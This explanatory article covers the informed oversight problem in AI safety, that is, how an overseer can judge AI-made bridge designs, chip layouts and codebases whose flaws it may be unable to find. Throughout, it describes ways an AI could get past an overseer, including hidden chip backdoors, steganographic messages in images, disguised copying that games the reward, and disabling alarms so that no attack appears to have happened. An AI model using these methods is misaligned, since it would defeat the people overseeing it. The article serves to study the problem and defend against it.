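# Informed oversight: judging AI-made designs whose flaws the overseer may be unable to find

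## The overseer's task and where the problem comes from

Informed oversight is a problem in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm. It arises whenever a person or a system has to judge an AI's work. The AI may have information about the work that the judge lacks, such as that a chapter was copied from someone else's novel, and without that information even a judge more capable than the AI can misjudge the work. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, named the problem in 2016. He was thinking mainly about how to train future systems, but an engineer who must approve or reject an AI-made design faces the same difficulty.

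### What the overseer signs for

Suppose an engineer has to judge an AI's design for a bridge. The AI provides drawings and calculations covering the span, the steel sections, the welds at each joint, and the loads the structure should carry. If the engineer accepts the design, a contractor will build the bridge, and correcting a mistake after that will require a strengthening programme at best. One welded joint can bear any single lorry but will crack after some years of repeated loading, because the calculation used the fatigue strength of a different kind of weld. The drawings all agree with one another and the arithmetic is right.

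A chip layout describes the shapes of the silicon and metal layers that a factory will produce. A large chip has billions of transistors, so nobody can read through its whole layout, and no update can change the wiring once the chip is made. The hidden flaw in a layout might be a small extra circuit that does nothing in ordinary use but, when it receives one particular sequence of input values, switches off the check that stops one program from reading another's memory.

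An overseer judging a repository, the folder of source files, tests and documentation that makes up a program, must consider more than whether the code works. A repository looks easier to judge because the overseer can run the code, change it and withdraw a bad release. But whoever accepts it will ship it to customers, maintain it for years and be responsible for having the right to use it. Suppose the AI took the compression routine from a project whose licence forbids commercial use, renamed the variables and reordered the functions. The routine works perfectly, so running it won't reveal the copying.

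The design, layout and repository are all *artifacts*, the finished things an AI hands over. The *overseer* is the person or system that judges the artifact and accepts it, rejects it or (during training) rewards it. The *intended standard* is what the overseer wants the artifact to satisfy. Much of it usually stays unwritten. For example, a client who orders a chip does not list every secret circuit it should not contain.

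A *flaw* is any breach of the intended standard. The weld is a *defect*, a fault that makes the artifact work wrongly under some conditions, and it counts as a defect whether or not the AI knows about it. The extra circuit is a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that its maker put in on purpose and that appears only under a condition the maker knows. The compression routine is *undisclosed copying*, which means taking wording, code, design or ideas from existing work without saying so. Each of these flaws can also occur in other kinds of artifact. For example, a codebase can contain a backdoor, and the best idea in a bridge design can be copied from a competitor.

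An overseer who examines or runs the artifact without knowing how the AI made it is doing *output inspection*. The overseer can also look at a *process record*: the sources the AI read, the steps it took, the attempts it discarded, its calls to outside tools and its written reasoning. This record helps a great deal with the compression routine. The working code gives no hint of what to compare it with, but a record of the AI opening the other project's files an hour earlier largely settles whether it copied them. The record may help very little with the weld, because the fatal step would be one table lookup among hundreds.

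### Why a wrong verdict does harm twice

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these by training the model rather than programming it line by line. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces an output, an overseer or an automatic stand-in gives it a score, called the *reward*, and a procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. This cycle repeats many times. The procedure has access only to the score, not to the intended standard, so errors in judging the outputs affect what the model learns.

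If an overseer approves a bad artifact during training, someone may use it, and the model also becomes more likely to produce others like it. A firm that buys a bridge design faces only the first risk, unless its verdict goes back to the developer as feedback.

In an invented example, each accepted codebase earns a reward of 1 and each rejected one earns 0. When the model writes its routines from scratch, the overseer accepts 70% of the codebases, since original work sometimes has bugs. Copied routines always work, and the overseer recognises one copy in ten and accepts the rest. Copying then earns 0.9 on average against 0.7 for original work, so training moves the model towards copying, even though the overseer rejects every copy they recognise. Training would favour original work only if the overseer caught more than three copies in ten. The model can learn to copy without intending to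 cheat, as long as copying sometimes appears among its outputs and scores well.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes a related worry. Their example is a system that learns to play video games, with the game's score as its reward. If it finds a glitch that yields a very high score, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game that the programmers cared about. They add that a more capable system can do worse at what the programmers wanted, because it is better at finding such loopholes. The same problem arises when a human reviewer replaces the scoring code, since anything the reviewer reliably fails to notice is also a loophole.

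### How the problem got its name

The problem arose from Christiano's proposal to build "approval-directed agents", AI systems that aim to do what a trusted human would approve of, given time to consider. Taylor and colleagues explain that this aim might be easier to write down than the whole of human values, and that a system might pursue it without many bad side effects. Researchers had already trained simple learners on human ratings of their actions, so a method was available. But the proposal works only if the human can tell a good action from a bad one. The natural reply is to let a more capable agent oversee a less capable one, but even a more capable overseer may be unable to find the flaws in the other agent's work.

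Christiano discussed the problem in two 2016 posts, "Adequate oversight" in February and "The informed oversight problem" in March. A wiki entry by jessicat (2016), *Informed oversight*, last edited on 24 March, refers readers to both. (jessicat is the user name of Jessica Taylor, the first author of the agenda.) According to the entry, overseeing an agent can be difficult even for someone smarter than the agent, because the agent may have thoughts while choosing its output that the overseer never has.

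Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had until then concentrated on the mathematics of ideal reasoning. In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that three people, half of its team, would spend most of their time for at least a year on systems built with machine learning. The agenda followed on 27 July, and *New paper* (2016), MIRI's post introducing it, put the planned effort at about half of the institute's time from then on.

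Informed oversight is the third of the agenda's eight research topics, between imitating humans and giving a system goals about the world rather than about its own sensors. Taylor and colleagues imagine an AI that learns to write novels. Even if the AI is much less intelligent than its human judge, it can plagiarise a novel and disguise the text with a simple rewriting scheme, so that a text search finds nothing. A reader with both books side by side would see the copying at once, but the judge does not know which book to compare.

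The agenda describes the problem as how to train systems to take actions that "can be accurately assessed by overseers". Christiano words the question in much the same way in *AI alignment topics*, an undated list of research he hoped to fund. He asks how to train an AI both to act and to provide information that will help an overseer evaluate what it did. Both wordings place part of the burden on the AI, so closer scrutiny by the overseer is not enough. Taylor presented the agenda at the 2016 EA Global conference. According to the written version of her talk, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, she put this topic first among six problems, under the plainer heading "Actions are hard to evaluate", and credited Christiano with the term "informed oversight".

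In the agenda, Taylor and colleagues considered techniques for making models more transparent a good first step. But they acknowledged that none of these dealt with a highly capable system that might manipulate its supervisors, and that nobody could yet say what kind of statistical guarantee would justify an overseer's confidence. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, William Saunders later looked for a way to make an AI avoid forbidden actions even when the action alone does not reveal that it is forbidden. His scheme assumes that the AI correctly understands the modified rewards and that one can describe a set of pieces of advice, at least one of which would always allow the overseer to detect the concealment. He left open how to describe such a set in general and how to estimate the chance of detection. For a chip with a backdoor, the assumption about advice is demanding,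 since anyone who could describe that set would already know a good deal about where to look.

In a later note, Christiano wrote that by the end of 2016 informed oversight no longer seemed to him the most serious problem.

The term is still used, though. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats informed oversight as a principle for ruling out misalignment, which it defines as a system producing outputs for reasons of its own that people would not endorse. If overseers know everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output, and always judge correctly on that basis, they can rule out misalignment. What an AI "knows" here includes things it could not explain, such as rules of thumb that training has built into it. The principle does not cover harms the AI knew nothing about, so it may not cover the bad weld, but it does cover the backdoor and the copied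 routine. The paper leaves open whether the approach will work in practice.

### Expensive feedback and missing information

Informed oversight is easy to confuse with *scalable oversight*, a problem that Dario Amodei, Christiano and colleagues described in the same year in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to Taylor and colleagues, scalable oversight is hard because human feedback is expensive and a small amount has to suffice, while informed oversight is hard because the system is complex and may be deceptive, even if feedback is inexpensive.

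Suppose a team of engineers needs a month to check one chip layout, and the AI produces fifty a day. The developer can pay for verdicts on only a handful and must train the AI on those, which is scalable oversight in the 2016 sense. But if the same team had unlimited time for one layout and still could not find the circuit that switches off memory protection, a bigger budget for feedback would not help, because the team would lack something the AI had when it placed the circuit.

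The term "scalable oversight" has since broadened. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines it as the problem of giving accurate training supervision to powerful, opaque systems even when their tasks are "too complex for direct human understanding and verification". This definition no longer mentions cost, and it covers most of what Christiano called informed oversight, so recent work on that narrower problem often appears under the name "scalable oversight".

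Overseers at work tend to meet both difficulties together. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how their job has changed. With older systems, the overseer checked a single prediction or risk score. Code and long texts often have no single correct answer to check against, and AI agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one, produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. When several models divide the work as planner, executor and evaluator, their interaction can obscure critical information before a person sees any output. Speed alone would mean that feedback takes too much time and effort. The lost information raises Christiano's problem, that the overseer may be unable to find a flaw, and this can happen even if none of the models hid anything on purpose.

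*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues, without measurements, that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts could not understand. The argument is persuasive for codebases, where a competent programmer could follow almost any single change but has too many to read. It fits the chip less well, because a patient expert with a single layout may already fail to find a backdoor.

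What an organisation should buy depends on which difficulty dominates. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses the phrase "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight a process needs and what it gets, and points out that cost or negligence can keep people from overseeing a process even when they are able to. If the gap comes from volume, more reviewers will narrow it. If it comes from a flaw that inspecting the output cannot reveal, the extra reviewers will look at the same layout and miss the same circuit, and the money would be better spent on finding out how the AI made the design.

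*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also claims that approving AI-written output without comprehending it is meaningless. That seems too strong as a rule for every artifact. An overseer might reasonably accept the part of a chip that multiplies numbers because of a computer-checked proof, without having followed the layout. The rule is much harder to dismiss for the compression routine. A proof that the code compresses files correctly doesn't show where the code came from, and an overseer who approves it without knowing is trusting that the AI didn't copy it.

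## Why a more capable overseer can still misjudge the finished work

If an overseer misses a backdoor because they are too slow or inexperienced, a better overseer would solve the problem. But a better overseer can still fail in other cases, and Christiano's post on the informed oversight problem uses a small game between two agents to show why. The game leaves out the engineering and considers only what each agent knows.

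### The game between A and B

Agent A, the AI, receives an input x and produces an output y. For the bridge, x is the client's brief and y is the design. Agent B, the overseer, looks at both and gives a score, B(x, y), which A receives as its reward. The output also has a true value, U(x, y), which is how well it meets the intended standard. Training pushes A towards outputs that score well with B, but the developer wants A to maximise U "to the best of A's ability", in Christiano's words, quoted by Saunders. By this standard, oversight has failed if A had the information to tell that the design was bad and still earned a high score for it, but not if A designed a mediocre bridge because it is a mediocre engineer.

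B's scores don't have to be correct for this to work. According to jessicat, B's score should be an "efficient" estimate of U relative to A, meaning that A cannot predict the direction of B's error. Suppose A can submit a sound design worth 0.8 or one with the bad weld worth 0.6. If B's scores are off by 0.1 in a random direction, A still expects 0.8 for the sound design and 0.6 for the other, so it does best by submitting the sound one. But if B never notices the weld and likes the lower price, B might score the bad design at 0.9. If any part of A has picked up on this pattern, A can expect a higher score for submitting the bad design.

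If B knows everything that A knows, the condition holds. Suppose B's score is always its best estimate of U given the information it has. A could predict that the score was too high only by using some fact that B also has, and B would already have lowered the score to account for that fact. This follows from the law of iterated expectations, provided A and B start from the same beliefs and both reason correctly. The output with the highest expected score is then also the one with the highest expected U.

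Christiano found that B can be more capable than A without knowing what A knows. B could have any thought that A had, given time and a reason to have it. But A may notice something while producing y that B, looking only at y, has no reason to consider. The engineer can look up the fatigue strength of the weld, but has no reason to check that number rather than any other.

In a written discussion with the AI safety company Conjecture in December 2022, Christiano restated the requirement for oversight as ensuring that any action the AI knows to be bad predictably gets a low reward. This is demanding because B has to keep up with everything A might notice.

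### A cheat that takes one query

Christiano's post makes the gap precise with a model built on an *oracle* O, a black box that takes in a string of bits and returns another. Both agents can query O, but neither can see how it works. For example, O might take and return 200-bit strings, and x might be a 20-bit string. A's task is to find a string y for which O(y) begins with x. Such a y has a true value of 1, and any other string has 0.

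The oracle's answers look random, with one exception. Writing x twice after any 160-bit string z gives the 200-bit string zxx, and the oracle's answer to zxx always passes the test, because if A feeds O(zxx) back into the oracle, the result begins with x. The intended standard excludes these answers, so their true value is 0 even though they pass. In this they resemble the copied compression routine.

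An honest A tries one string after another. Each has a one in 2²⁰ chance of working, so the search takes about a million queries on average. A cheating A picks any z, queries zxx once and hands over the answer as y. B then queries y to check it. In both cases, the answer to B's query begins with x, and B awards 1.

If A can make only 1,000 queries per task, honest search succeeds about once in a thousand tasks, while the cheat succeeds every time. Training would converge on the cheat very quickly once A had found it by chance.

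To be certain that y is not a cheat, B would have to rule out every possible z. There are 2¹⁶⁰ of them, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, so checking them all at a billion billion queries a second would take roughly 5 × 10²² years. Making B stronger by any ordinary margin hardly helps. If B can make a million queries for every one that an honest A needs, it can make 2⁴⁰ queries in total, and its chance of finding the right z is about one in 2¹²⁰.

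If B has the complete list of A's queries, B can look for one of the form zxx whose answer was y and confirm it with one further query. An overseer far weaker than A could do this. The list must be complete, because a cheating A could avoid detection by leaving out a single query.

The rarity of cheats does not protect B, because A did not pick its string at random. About 2¹⁸⁰ strings pass the test, and only about 2¹⁶⁰ of those are cheats, so a passing string picked at random would be a cheat about one time in a million. For the same reason, the fact that few chip layouts contain backdoors shouldn't reassure an overseer much if the layout comes from a maker who may have had a reason to add one.

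Saunders's scheme for deterring forbidden actions, which makes the penalty larger as detection becomes less likely, works in theory in this model. B draws one z at random and checks whether O(zxx) equals y. This catches a cheat once in 2¹⁶⁰ attempts, so a penalty of more than 2¹⁶⁰ gives cheating a negative expected reward. An A that understood the rules and could calculate this would stay honest. But a training procedure that learns only from rewards it has given would need around 10⁴⁸ cheats to apply the penalty once, so the scheme depends almost entirely on A understanding a penalty that is never applied in practice.

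Plagiarism requires a smaller penalty. If A copies one book from a library of a million and B compares the text with a single book drawn at random, the penalty has to exceed a million. Saunders points out that, as a side effect, an A that is unsure whether its essay accidentally resembles an existing one will avoid writing about Shakespeare, a subject many people have written about, and will write about an obscure blog post instead, even if the overseer would value the Shakespeare essay more. The penalty also encourages A, when in doubt, to prefer actions that would be hardest to detect if they were wrong.

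The oracle model proves that a more capable overseer can fail. Because Christiano built the oracle to contain the cheat, the model can't be used to estimate how often real tasks allow this kind of failure.

### Work the AI can prove good, and work it cannot

Some cases that look just as hopeless are easy to fix. jessicat gives the example of a partial Sudoku solution. The overseer wants a partly filled grid that can be completed, and A produces one by solving the whole puzzle and handing over only some of the digits. The puzzle must have many solutions, unlike the ones in newspapers. B can solve it too, but most of the solutions B finds won't match A's digits, so they don't show whether A's grid can be completed.

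A partly filled Sudoku can break no visible rule and still be impossible to finish. In a four-by-four grid, each row, column and two-by-two block must contain the digits 1 to 4. If the first three cells of the top row contain 1, 2 and 3, and the third cell down the last column contains 4, no digit repeats, but the last cell of the top row needs a 4 and its column already has one. This is easy to see on a small grid. On a very large one, finding the contradiction may take an enormous search, though it is still easy to fill in digits that break no visible rule.

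A can fix this problem by giving B the rest of its solution. B can check a full grid in moments and can refuse to reward any partial grid that comes without a full one.

Another of jessicat's examples uses SHA-256, a published formula that quickly turns any text into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the text, so SHA-256 is thought to be a *one-way function*. Suppose the overseer wants strings that SHA-256 produces from some text beginning with 111. However clever B is, it cannot recognise such a string by looking at it. Again A can show that a string qualifies, this time by revealing the text, which B can run through the formula.

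The difficulty returns when the overseer instead wants a string that SHA-256 does *not* produce from any short text beginning with 111. An honest A can easily find one by choosing at random. If "short" means up to 100 further bits, about 2¹⁰¹ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings are forbidden, so a random string is practically certain to be fine. A text that produced the string would prove it bad, but A has no comparably short proof to show B that no such text exists.

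In this example, B could insist that A generate the string in a provably random way, perhaps from coin flips that B supplies. Cryptographers do something similar when they take constants from the digits of pi to show that they did not choose them for a secret purpose. jessicat doubts that this method extends much further. It would not work for the chip, because a useful layout requires millions of deliberate choices, and the AI can't make those at random to show that it has no secret purpose.

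The same entry gives the example of an overseer who wants pictures of cats that contain no secret messages. Hiding a message in a picture, a form of *steganography*, is easy. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with three colour values per pixel has three million lowest-order bits, enough to store about 375,000 characters, the length of a short novel. Changing those bits alters the colours too slightly for anyone to see. If A encrypts the text first, it looks like noise to anyone without the key. A could prove that a picture contains a message by revealing the key, but it has no similar way to prove that a picture contains none.

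An unsigned comment under jessicat's entry treats this contrast as the central problem. With the Sudoku and with the string that must come from a text beginning with 111, A can justify its answer, and B can easily give it a reason to do so. With the hidden message and the forbidden string, a short proof can show only that an answer is bad. The commenter adds that realistic cases usually have many arguments on both sides, and asks how an overseer could elicit the negative ones. One idea is to reward A for reporting arguments against its own work, but this gives A a reason to choose actions that leave it plenty to report.

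In all these examples, bad work can be easier to do than to detect. The effect on A's incentives varies. For example, if B can't tell clean cat pictures from ones with hidden messages, it must give them all the same score, so the reward gives A no reason to leave the messages out.

An AI has no reason to do bad work just because it would score the same as good work. In the oracle model, cheating has an advantage because it takes one query instead of a million. The copied compression routine has the same advantage, since copying working code is quicker than writing it. Hiding a message or adding an extra circuit to a chip takes more effort, so an AI that cared only about its score and saving effort would do neither. A backdoor therefore needs another cause, such as a goal the AI picked up during training or an attacker's tampering with its training data. Based on the reward alone, overseers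 have more reason to expect shortcuts than sabotage, though sabotage may do more damage.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long taken part in online discussions of AI safety, pressed Christiano on this in a series of comments. Christiano was then working on *iterated amplification*, a plan for training a series of increasingly capable AI systems. At each stage, a human consults many copies of the current AI, and this combined overseer trains the next one. Dai pointed out that such an overseer sees everything the new AI sees and has more computing power, and asked why it would misjudge anything.

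By this time Christiano had a more serious example than plagiarised art, an AI that defends a computer system against attackers. Its owner gives it a high reward whenever there seems to have been no attack. The AI then looks for actions that will lead the owner to conclude "I wasn't attacked", such as disabling the alarms. The overseer may watch every bit that crosses the network and still learn almost nothing, because a dangerous sequence of bits can look harmless.

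Christiano answered the point about computing power by saying that the overseer has to be more capable "in the stronger sense of knowing every particular thing the agent knows". Training teaches the AI to recognise patterns in a huge number of examples. The overseer can study the same examples, but it may not find everything the AI learned.

A variation on the oracle model illustrates this reply. With 20-bit inputs, there are only about a million possible tasks. Suppose A has memorised a cheat for each one during training, in a table of about 26 megabytes. A then makes no queries when it receives a task, and B can see the input, the output and an empty list of queries. However much computing power B has, short of enough for the impossible search, it can't tell whether the output is a memorised cheat or a memorised honest answer. To catch the cheat, B would have to find out where the table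 came from or what A's parameters contain about it. The second approach leads to what Christiano calls universality, the ability to work out everything a model knows.

Dai suggested a simpler defence, which is to give a low score to any action whose rationale the overseer can't understand and let the AI attach an explanation. Christiano objected that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an overseer who rejects them all gives up their benefits. A more capable overseer might understand those actions later, but by then the AI would be proposing still more sophisticated ones. He also argued that explanations can help an overseer see why an action is good, but the overseer may instead need a hint about why it is bad. Finally, he questioned whether "only accept actions that we understand" is a workable rule, since any action has many consequences the overseer understands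 and many that they don't.

Later work on training by approval has the same limit. A guest on the podcast AXRP (2025) described a method in which the AI's reward for each step depends on the overseer's approval of that step and not on rewards from later steps. This removes the incentive for long schemes that the overseer doesn't understand, such as tampering with the reward signal now to collect more reward later. But the guest acknowledged that the AI can still have an incentive to win approval by bad means within a single step. An AI could have this incentive when it hands over a finished chip layout, because that can be a single step.

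Dai then asked whether the overseer could consider how much they would approve of the action if they had thought of it themselves. Under this proposal, they would sometimes approve a mistake, but they would make the same mistake if they were deciding alone. Christiano replied that people who make sophisticated decisions understand why those decisions work, unless they got lucky or ran a very powerful search. He conceded that overseers sometimes trust an action because similar ones have turned out well, and that this way of reasoning is too useful to give up.

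Dai was right to focus on this concession. A human security team that tries many measures and keeps whichever ones reduce the number of alarms could also break the alarms without knowing it. The danger comes from using an imperfect detector to select actions, whoever does the selecting. An AI in training makes it worse because it can try far more actions and may retain information about why the successful ones succeeded.

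Christiano clarified the exchange by explaining that he had been answering two different questions. If the overseer rejects whatever they can't understand, the system is safer but can't compete with systems built by less cautious developers, whereas a system whose overseer accepts whatever seems to have worked can compete but may be unsafe. Dai's low-score rule avoids the safety risk but leaves the system unable to compete. That drawback is often acceptable for a bridge, because conventional designs exist and work. It is more serious for a chip whose whole commercial value may lie in an arrangement that no human engineer would have found.

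Another participant admitted that the overseer in this plan would see everything and have more computing power, but thought the worry came mainly from the lack of any argument that the outcome would be good, along with some speculative accounts of how it might be bad. That seems a fair summary of where the exchange ended, since Dai had not shown that the problem goes away and Christiano had not shown that it would arise in a system built to his plan.

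### What changes when the overseer is weaker

More capability helps with some of these examples. An overseer who could complete any partial Sudoku would have no trouble with A's grid. If the forbidden strings came only from texts with 40 further bits, a well-equipped overseer could generate all of them (about a trillion) and check for a match. In the weld example, an overseer with enough time could recalculate every joint. But in the oracle model, each extra bit in z doubles B's work without adding to A's. Similarly, even a very capable overseer who tries random inputs is unlikely to trigger a backdoor that responds to one particular 128-bit sequence. An overseer deciding whether to use more powerful checking should therefore consider how fast the work of checking grows compared with the work of hiding the flaw.

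A stronger overseer can also be expensive to run, but Christiano thought this was manageable. If the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the AI, the developer can have it score fewer than one in ten of the AI's outputs.

A weaker overseer still needs A's information, but having it may no longer be enough. The argument that B will score correctly if it knows everything A knows assumes that B can draw the right conclusions from that knowledge. B can do so with a list of oracle queries, where it only has to look for one pattern, but it may not be able to with a long argument in physics. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with an argument nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or refuse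 because they don't understand it. A policy of refusing means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

A weaker overseer is also easier to mislead. In the exchange with Dai, one participant compared the AI to a lobbyist dealing with a politician, or a spy evading counterintelligence. Dai answered that lobbyists and spies have two advantages, which are that they know things their opponents don't and have more time to think about their one concern. An overseer with more computing power than the AI removes the second advantage, but a weaker overseer faces both. Dai also worried that if training pushes an AI hard enough towards looking good to its overseer, the AI will eventually find errors in the overseer's judgement. He considered this a separate problem from informed oversight, since the AI might find such an error without knowing anything about the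 work that the overseer doesn't.

An engineer reviewing an AI-designed bridge may be better than the AI at some questions and worse at others. They could catch a bad weld if someone pointed them to the right line of the calculation. But if the design also relies on an unfamiliar way of damping wind vibrations, they might read every step of the AI's reasoning and still be unable to tell whether it is sound.

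## Writing down the standard and sorting it by what could reveal a breach

An engineer who can't follow every part of an AI's bridge design can still decide what to check. They first split the intended standard into separate requirements, each of which the design either meets or breaks. "Every weld can carry the expected traffic for 120 years" is more useful than a broad requirement like "the bridge is safe", because someone could recalculate the welds and find one that fails. For each requirement, the engineer then asks what a breach would look like and where to look for it.

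A single wish can include requirements that need very different evidence to reveal a breach. A client who wants secure code probably wants the program never to send data over the network after reading a customer's file, and a log of one run could show a breach of that. The client also wants one customer's password to have no effect on what other customers see, and it takes at least two runs to show a breach of that. Finally, the client wants the program to have no backdoors, which may be impossible to check by running it.

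### How a bridge can meet its specification and still fail

An artifact can satisfy every written requirement, and so meet its specification, without meeting the intended standard. London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000 with up to 2,000 people on it at a time. According to Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an article by two of the bridge's engineers, the vertical movements stayed within the limits of normal good practice. But the bridge swayed sideways so much that people held on to the balustrades, and the decision to close it came two days after it opened.

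Suppose the only vibration requirement in the specification for such a bridge is that vertical movement under pedestrians must stay within normal limits. The Millennium Bridge would have met that requirement without giving the client what they wanted, which was a bridge that a crowd could cross comfortably.

Adding "and sideways movement" would help, but the overseer would also have to specify how many people are walking. The engineers' tests showed that each pedestrian pushes the bridge in the direction it is already swaying, with an average force of K × V, where V is the bridge's sideways velocity and K is a constant. If the bridge's damping resists with a force of D × V, then N pedestrians reduce the resistance to (D − NK) × V, ignoring differences in where they stand. The resistance reaches zero when N = D/K. Below that number the bridge hardly moves, and above it the sway grows until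 people can no longer walk normally.

*Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016) puts the critical number of pedestrians for the Millennium Bridge at about 165, so a trial with 100 people could have gone well. The engineers designed the repair for two people per square metre over the whole deck, compared with a peak of 1.3 to 1.5 on the opening day. They had to choose that figure themselves, and they expected it to need much discussion on future projects because a higher figure makes a bridge more expensive.

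An overseer might prefer a requirement that is easier to check, such as a minimum sideways frequency. Crowds can cause this kind of sway in bridges whose natural sideways frequency is below about 1.3 Hz (1.3 swings a second), a figure used in design guidance for footbridges. But a strict rule would reject the repaired bridge. Its centre span had a frequency of 0.49 Hz, and raising that above 1.3 Hz would have required at least nine times the stiffness. The engineers instead installed 37 dampers, which absorb the movement without making the bridge much stiffer.

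*Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* also questions the popular explanation that the wobble began when pedestrians fell into step. This is a reason to write the requirement as a limit on how far a crowded deck may move. The client would want that limit whatever caused the wobble, whereas a requirement about synchronised footsteps could address the wrong cause.

### Where a breach would show

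The overseer can find some breaches with enough inspection and testing of the artifact. An engineer can find the bad weld by recalculating every joint. If two wires on a chip run closer together than the factory can reliably print them, a program can find them by measuring every gap. If a function in a codebase loses data when the disk is full, anyone can discover this by filling a disk and running the function.

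Other breaches are present in the artifact, but finding them could take more work than anyone can do. The chip's backdoor might respond to only one 128-bit sequence out of about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A codebase could have a similar weakness in the part that generates encryption keys. Some generators use fixed constants, and whoever picks the constants may be able to keep a secret number that lets them predict every key, even though the constants look ordinary to everyone else.

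It is harder to hide a flaw this way in an ordinary bridge, because the stresses that lorries cause at a joint add up. Suppose the deck has 40 positions for lorries, and each can be empty or hold a light or a heavy lorry. Simulating all 3⁴⁰ arrangements, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, would take some 385,000 years at a million a second. But the engineer can find the worst case for a joint by placing a heavy lorry wherever one increases the stress there and leaving the other positions empty. This shortcut fails if the effects interact. For example, computer-controlled dampers might respond to wind, traffic and temperature together, and one rare combination might make them amplify the bridge's movement.

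A breach can also lie in how the artifact relates to something else, in which case examining the artifact alone cannot reveal it. Sometimes the overseer knows what to compare it with. For example, the Millennium Bridge had to fit between the river's navigation channel and the height restrictions around St Paul's Cathedral, and an engineer who knew both limits could check the drawings against them. Originality is harder to check because the source could be almost anything, as with the disguised novel that Taylor and colleagues imagined.

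| Where the breach lies | Bridge | Chip | Codebase | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the artifact, and visible with enough effort | A weld with the wrong fatigue strength | Wires too close together to print reliably | A function that loses data when the disk is full | Recalculation, measurement or an ordinary test |
| In the artifact, but infeasible to find | A rare combination of wind, traffic and temperature that makes the dampers amplify the movement | A backdoor with a 128-bit trigger | Constants that let their author predict encryption keys | The trigger or secret itself, or evidence of how the AI made the design |
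| In the artifact's relation to something else | A joint design taken from a competitor | A circuit block used without a licence | A compression routine whose licence forbids commercial use | The other work, or a record of what the AI consulted |

A breach can move from one row to another when the overseer learns something. If someone reveals a backdoor's trigger, a single test exposes the backdoor. The overseer can sometimes also move a breach by rewriting the requirement. For example, they can require a key generator's constants to come from a published source, such as the digits of pi, though this also rejects harmless constants from elsewhere.

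### Why one run may not reveal a leak

Secrecy requirements are difficult to sort this way because a leak may not be visible in any single run. Clarkson and Schneider explain why in *Hyperproperties* (2009). They call the sequence of states a system passes through in one run a *trace*, and they represent the system as the set T of all its possible traces. A *trace property* is a set P of permitted traces, and the system satisfies it if all its traces are in P, written T ⊆ P. The rule against sending data after reading a file is a trace property, so one trace in which the program does this proves a breach.

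Suppose a hospital program stores a patient's test result as a secret 0 or 1 and displays a public digit. In one run, both are 1. The program may be displaying the secret, or it may always display 1. To find out, the overseer can run it again with the same public inputs and a secret result of 0. If the digit changes to 0 and the program uses no randomness, the secret must have affected the digit. The overseer needs both runs to detect the leak because neither is wrong by itself.

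Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a *hyperproperty* H as a set of sets of traces. Each member of H is the complete behaviour of one acceptable system, so a system whose set of traces is T satisfies the requirement if T ∈ H. *Noninterference*, a standard secrecy requirement, is a hyperproperty. It requires that commands from users with high security clearance do not affect what users with low clearance observe.

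Some leaks take more than two runs to show up. If a chip splits a key into five shares, all of which are needed to rebuild it, and outputs a different share in each of five runs, any four runs will look acceptable. When two runs are enough to expose a leak, the overseer can avoid comparing separate runs by making a second copy of the program with every variable renamed and running both copies as one program. If the public variables start out equal in both copies, they must also end up equal, whatever the secrets are. This is a trace property of the combined program, so ordinary testing and proof methods apply. Combining the copies doesn't make a rare leak any easier to find by chance.

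There are also requirements that no finite number of runs can disprove, such as a mean response time of at most one second over all runs. However many slow runs the overseer has seen, enough fast ones could still bring the mean down. The overseer could instead require every response to take less than a second, which a single slow response would violate. But that would reject a system that is only occasionally slow, even if the client would be happy with it.

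Hyperproperties also cause trouble for an overseer who approves a design and then checks that the finished code does only what the design allowed. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, the approved design may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the design meets the requirement that the possible outputs not depend on the secret. The finished program always outputs the secret, which the design allowed, so it passes the overseer's check even though it violates the requirement.

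The requirement in this example was weak from the start. If the design picks each of its three options equally often, its output matches the secret two times in three, so an outsider can make a good guess at the secret. A stricter requirement is that runs with the same public inputs must look the same to the public. The original design fails this requirement, and any program that meets it will still do so after someone removes some of the program's possible behaviours.

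### Flaws the AI knows about and flaws nobody knows about

Whether the AI could help the overseer find a breach depends on whether the AI has the relevant information, which the breach's location doesn't settle. Google DeepMind's definition of informed oversight also depends on what information the AI has, because it requires overseers to know everything the AI "knew" and to judge it correctly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes "knew" more precise by distinguishing two kinds of reason for a harmful output. An *intrinsic* reason is a factor that the AI could in principle predict, so it must be present in the AI or its training process. A factor counts if, for example, researchers could train a *probe*, a small model that reads the AI's internal activity, to predict it. An *extrinsic* reason comes from the AI's surroundings. For example, an AI might make a joke about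 death without having been told that the user is at a funeral.

By this definition, the bad weld could count as known or unknown. If the AI had learned the right fatigue strength and something in its internal activity distinguished the two kinds of weld, the flaw would be known, even if the AI never mentioned it. If the steel supplier had given false figures and the AI had no way to tell, the flaw would be unknown.

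Informed oversight doesn't cover flaws that the AI itself is unaware of. In the paper's example, an AI designs a new compound with unexpectedly destructive properties. An overseer who knew everything the AI knew about the compound would still approve it. DeepMind treats such cases as *mistakes*, which need other safeguards.

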